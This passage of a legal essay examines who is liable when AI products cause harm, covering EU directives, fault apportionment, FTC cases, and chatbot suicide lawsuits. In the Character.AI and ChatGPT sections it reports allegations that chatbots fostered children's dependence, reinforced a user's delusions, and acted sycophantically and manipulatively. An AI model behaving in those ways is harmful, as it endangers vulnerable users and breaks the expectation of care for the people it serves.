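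The new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date forward by one day. Earlier products stay under the old law. Each member state must write the Directive into national law, and many are late. By August, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and it takes effect on December 9 (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee has backed a law that would start on January 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). If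 a state misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that a defendant had been careless, and the carelessness had probably influenced what the AI system did, courts would have presumed that the carelessness was the cause. This would have helped people the product rules do not cover, such as a patient suing a hospital for using a classifier badly. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, while the centre-right said that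 the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act does not give victims compensation, so it is a poor substitute for a rule about proof.

### Who pays?

A patient rarely has to identify which engineer was careless, because employers are liable for the negligence of employees acting within their jobs. They are usually not liable for the negligence of independent contractors, and Choi warns that AI companies could avoid responsibility by outsourcing work such as compiling and cleaning data. But a company can still be negligent in choosing a contractor or failing to check the contractor's work.

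When several defendants are liable, the jury usually assigns each a percentage of the fault. Suppose it puts the patient's loss at $150,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the company, 30% to a labelling supplier that is now bankrupt, and 10% to the hospital. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the patient gets $90,000 from the company and $15,000 from the hospital, and loses the other $45,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $150,000 from either solvent defendant, which can try to recover the excess from the others. This protects her from the supplier's bankruptcy, but it could leave a hospital that was 10% at fault paying most of the damages.

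American states differ on which rule to use, and some combine them. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering. When several businesses are liable under the EU Directive, their liability is joint and several, which suits long supply chains because the patient does not have to work out who did what.

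Percentages of fault depend on how careless each party was and how much it contributed. The three suppliers of wrong labels contributed equally, but a jury could give a larger share to one that had skipped its checks to save money. A jury could therefore start from a Shapley calculation, but it would still have to judge how careless each party was.

Companies also divide liability among themselves by contract. A supplier might promise to reimburse the company for any claim that its labels cause, or limit its liability to the price of the images. Cobbe and colleagues argue that large AI providers structure their supply chains to keep control and commercial advantage while minimising their legal risk. Smaller customers, bound by standard terms, may therefore pay for the provider's faults. Such terms normally do not bind a patient who never agreed to them, and the EU Directive forbids manufacturers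 to exclude their liability to injured people by contract. The Directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small software company whose component it uses. This reduces a start-up's risk of bankruptcy, and the patient can still claim from either company.

### When a deployer retrains the model

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes the invented classifier on its own photographs, the catch rate on dark skin falls from 70% to 60%, and the retrained version misses a patient's melanoma. The counterfactual is unusually easy to test here because the original model still exists, so an expert can run the patient's photograph through both versions. If the original catches the melanoma, the hospital's retraining was a but-for cause of the miss. If the original also misses it, the fault was probably there when the company sold the classifier. The company and the hospital therefore both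 have good reason to keep a copy of the original.

Under the EU Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Unless product-safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and alters or increases the danger. A company whose risk assessment said it expected hospitals to fine-tune its classifier might therefore remain the only manufacturer.

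The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence works for a car with new wheels and faulty brakes. It is harder to apply to a neural network because fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, so a court might have to ask whether the model's behaviour changed, rather than whether the part did. The original manufacturer can argue that the defect did not exist when it sold the product, unless the defect comes from software or updates that it still controlled.

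### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault for a bystander's death in a Model S crash and assigned the other 67% to the driver, McGee. Tesla owes about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The $43 million is Tesla's third of the $129 million total loss, because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. The punitive damages were for Tesla alone.

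The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. They did not need to trace the crash to particular training data. McGee had his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road, but the jury still held that a company can share the blame for a driver's inattention if it could have foreseen that inattention. In the Uber case, by contrast, only the driver bore criminal blame.

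Tesla appealed. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as they say Florida law requires. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. The effect of the limit would depend on whether the court applies it to Tesla's share of the compensation or to the full amount. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would cut the $200 million punitive award by $72 million. Three times the full amount is $387 million, so the award would not change.

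## What have courts and regulators decided so far?

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* blamed the company for letting inattentive drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, not for how it had trained the system. In other cases about learned systems, too, people complain about data, training or testing, but the legal claim is often about an advertisement, a missing warning or a product's design. Many cases settle before anyone decides what happened.

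### An AI detector trained on academic abstracts

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a program for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, accused the company of having no basis for that figure. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had taken the model from Hugging Face and had not trained or fine-tuned it. Students in Norway had posted it there after writing an undergraduate thesis. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and had put "academic" in its name. Workado told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, and that it also recognised text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

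The advertised 98.3% accuracy came from the students' tests on academic writing. They had also published results for other kinds of text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain prose, so its customers needed these figures. Anyone who read the students' results could have seen the evaluation gap. It is hard to blame the students, who had made clear what their model was for.

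An FTC official overstated the problem by saying the detector "did no better than a coin toss". If both figures come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model classified about 96% of the human texts correctly (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8). It would therefore wrongly flag about one human text in 24, compared with half for a coin toss. The 98% claim was still false for the text that customers submitted.

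Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. The company paid no fine. It must email its subscribers about the case and may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence. Each violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires Workado, when it relies on a test to support a claim, to keep the test data, any documents on how it avoided overlap with the training data, and any documents on why the test data suit the expected uses. This is closer to a record of reasons than what most AI laws now in force require. But the duty applies only when Workado makes a claim, so the company could largely avoid it by advertising nothing about accuracy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the FTC to call the company's conduct unfair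 as well as deceptive, and to require independent testing. The FTC declined both requests, saying its order already addressed the alleged conduct.

The order is due to last 20 years, and the FTC's *Workado, LLC* case page still listed it in January 2026. The FTC can end such orders early, as it did in December 2025 when it cancelled one against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the president had told the agency in his AI Action Plan to review orders that burden AI innovation. Workado's order is probably less likely to be cancelled, because commissioners serving under the same president approved it 3–0.

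### IntelliVision's 100,000 faces

The FTC had brought a similar case in December 2024 against IntelliVision, which makes face recognition software. The company advertised that it had trained its software on millions of faces from around the world and that the software had no racial or gender bias. The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people, and that IntelliVision had increased the number of images by making altered copies, which add no new faces. The FTC also said the company lacked evidence for its claim about bias.

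IntelliVision also settled, and an order that became final in January 2025 forbids it from making unsupported claims about accuracy or bias. The FTC challenged the company for misstating how many people were in its training data, not for using only 100,000. If the company had advertised the true number, that part of the case would not have existed, even with the same software.

The invented skin-cancer company could face a case like this if it advertised its 94% catch rate to hospitals with mostly dark-skinned patients. The FTC could compare the advertisement with the company's own result of 21 out of 30, without having to find a patient whose melanoma the classifier had missed.

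### Rite Aid's photographs of suspected shoplifters

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of theft. The system compared shoppers with a database of images, many of poor quality, which staff had taken from security cameras, phones and other sources. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had done too little to keep poor images out of the database, and had failed to monitor false matches. The system had produced thousands of false matches, more often in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. In one incident, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

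Enrolment images are not training data, so a better-trained model would not have fully solved the problem. Rite Aid chose the images and went ahead without testing the technology. One of the outside suppliers that sold it the technology disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its contract, which should have made a careful buyer more inclined to run its own test.

The FTC accused Rite Aid of an unfair practice, meaning one that is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and whose benefits do not outweigh that injury. This standard resembles the weighing of costs and risks in negligence law. Unlike the legal ground in the Workado case, it does not depend on an advertisement, so the FTC was objecting to the poor images and the missing tests themselves.

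No court ruled on the FTC's allegations. Rite Aid disputed them and said it had tried the technology in a limited number of shops and stopped years earlier, but it accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. The ban now has little practical effect because the chain went bankrupt and closed its last shops in 2025.

### Deleting models as a remedy

Rite Aid also had to delete the photographs it had collected for the system, along with any models or algorithms built from them. The FTC first imposed this kind of remedy in 2019, on the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models it had trained on its users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

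The model has to be deleted because deleting the data alone leaves the company with most of the benefit. Suppose 200 of the invented company's 10,000 images came from patients who had never agreed to their use. Once training has ended, the classifier works just as well without the files. An order to delete the model removes that benefit by requiring the company to find and destroy every model it trained on the 200 images, and to certify that it has done so. The company can then train a new model on the other 9,800.

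How much a company loses by deleting a model has little to do with how much the unlawful data mattered. The 200 images may have made no measurable difference, but the company would lose the whole classifier, because nobody can reliably remove their effect from the weights. The loss is a few hours of computing for a small classifier but could be hundreds of millions of dollars for a large language model, which gives the company a strong reason to settle on other terms. When Anthropic settled a class action over the books it had used to train its Claude models, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which Edelson PC (2026), one of the law firms involved, describes as the largest reported recovery in an AI copyright case. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but it kept its models.

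Deletion suits data that a company had no right to use, but it does much less to remedy lawful data that are inadequate. If a regulator made the invented company delete its classifier because only 300 images showed dark skin, light-skinned patients would lose a useful tool, and the company would not have to collect better images. Suspending sales until it collected them might be more useful.

Deletion can also destroy evidence. A patient needs the original data and model for comparison if she wants to prove that extra images would have saved her. A regulator could avoid this by letting an independent custodian keep a sealed copy for use in lawsuits.

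### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the app was designed to make children dependent on it and lacked basic protections. She also blamed the training data, which she said included toxic and sexually explicit conversations.

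The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow her claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that point that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

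Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes this as a feature-by-feature approach. A court can ask whether a specific feature, such as a default setting or a safeguard, resembles the design choices that product law already covers, without deciding whether all software is a product. That helps plaintiffs reach discovery. But the approach is much easier to apply to an age check than to the contents of a training set, which affect everything the chatbot does.

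Google remained in the case because Garcia had sufficiently alleged that it gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers, according to Tech Justice Law, which represents her. The founders remained because of their personal involvement in the product. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered whether the training data had contributed to Sewell's death.

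### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their case comes closest of these to blaming a stopping decision. They allege that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's release up to May 2024 to beat a Google announcement, and cut safety testing to a week to meet the new date. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's messages were but did not end the conversations. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous product to market.

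OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its answer that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also argued he had misused the chatbot and broken its terms of service.

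The argument about Adam's history could matter a great deal to causation. The argument about misuse seems weaker, since OpenAI could easily foresee that some distressed teenagers would talk to ChatGPT about suicide, whatever its terms said. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If its tests before release were mostly short exchanges, that would be a foreseeable gap in evaluation. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update two weeks after Adam died, so the update is less useful to the family than it may appear.

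Even if the family in *Raine v. OpenAI* proves that OpenAI shortened the tests, they may struggle to show that longer ones would have prevented Adam's death. The complaint offers ways around this problem, since four of its seven claims concern defective design or a failure to warn, and two of those four are for strict liability. None is specifically for careless testing, though the week of tests could be evidence for the negligence claims.

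### The other ChatGPT lawsuits

In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven more suits claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative, as Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026, a San Francisco court brought twelve cases together for joint handling, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge there could be 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

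One dispute is whether product law applies. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", not a product. If the court agrees, the strict liability claims would probably fail and the families would have to prove negligence. The *Garcia* ruling supports the families, but a federal judge's decision in Florida does not bind a California state court.

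The facts also differ from case to case. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued in October 2026. According to a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), which also represents them, he had no history of mental health problems before ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If that is right, OpenAI could not point to earlier suicidal thoughts, as it has in Adam's case.

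Other suits concern decisions made after training and testing. Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI's safety staff had identified the attacker as a threat eight months earlier and urged managers to tell the police. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police. In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, the company says it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

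Most rulings so far have been about procedure. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge refused to pause or dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. OpenAI had argued that a similar case in state court should take priority. The judge found that OpenAI had been "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law", Courthouse News reported, but did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible, and none of the coordinated cases appears to have reached a trial.

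### Eight states sue OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. The states mainly accuse the company of deceptively presenting its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued in June under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims.

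The states allege that OpenAI rushed successive releases with too little safety testing, even though whistleblowers had warned of the dangers. Iowa goes furthest, with a separate count about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents. In most of the suits, though, the states cite poor testing mainly as evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false.

A state suing for deception has an easier task than a family suing over a death. The state generally has to show that the company made a misleading statement that mattered to consumers, but not that a specific training choice caused anyone's death. OpenAI will probably point to its published warnings and system cards, and argue that general statements about safety are not promises that nothing will go wrong. That could be a good answer to some of the claims, because a word such as "trustworthy" is much harder to disprove than Workado's claim of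 98% accuracy.

### Mobley v. Workday

The discrimination case against Workday tests whether a software supplier can be responsible for decisions that its customers make. Many employers use Workday's software to sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's tools had learned from biased data and screened out applicants because of race, age and disability.

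Workday replied that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions. But American employment discrimination law also covers an employer's "agents". In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent if employers had handed the traditional task of rejecting candidates to its software, as Mobley alleged. A company that only supplied a spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if an employer used the spreadsheet to discriminate. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

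In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday said its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period covered, so the group could be very large. The company denies discriminating and stressed that the ruling was preliminary and rested on allegations. The speed of Mobley's rejection suggests no person read his application, but it does not show that the software treated older people worse.

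The ruling on agents matters for supply chains, where each company tends to say that another made the decision. The ruling would help an applicant even if nobody could identify a fault in the training data, because a disparate-impact claim does not depend on finding one.

### Findings, settlements and allegations

The table shows what each plaintiff or regulator blamed and how far the case went.

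| Case | Decision blamed | Main legal ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Selling a model for text it was not trained on | Deceptive advertising | Settled, nothing admitted |
| IntelliVision | Overstating the number and variety of training faces | Deceptive advertising | Settled |
| Rite Aid | Poor enrolment images and no accuracy test | Unfair practice | Settled, allegations disputed |
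| *Garcia* | Missing protections for children; training data | Product liability and negligence | Settled after most claims survived dismissal |
| *Raine* | Shortened testing; design and warnings | Product liability and negligence | Allegations, which OpenAI denies |
| Eight states | Safety claims; too little testing | Mainly consumer protection | Allegations |
| *Mobley* | Screening tools that allegedly learned from biased data | Employment discrimination | Allowed to proceed; 2024 and 2025 rulings did not decide the facts |

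No court or regulator in these cases found, after hearing the evidence, that a particular choice about data, training or stopping was at fault. Rite Aid is the only case in which the authorities treated poor data and missing tests as the legal wrong itself, and it ended in a settlement. Three of the seven rows are mainly about what a company told its customers, and two about a product's design or warnings. No one in any of the seven blames a developer for ending a training run too early or too late.

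Seven matters are too few for a reliable rate, and they are not a random sample. But the pattern is what one would expect given how hard each kind of claim is to prove. The FTC could show that Workado's advertisement was wrong by reading a public web page. To show that Character.AI's training data had contributed to a boy's death, Garcia would have needed the data, the model and experts to retrain it, and the defendants would have disputed every step. A plaintiff with a limited budget has good reason to sue over the missing age check instead.

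A trial might not change this. If *Raine* reaches a jury and the family wins, the jurors might find only that ChatGPT's design was defective or its warnings inadequate. They could award millions of dollars without deciding whether a week of testing was too short. The judge could ask them to decide that separately on the verdict form, but the family's lawyers might prefer not to risk the extra question if they can win without it.
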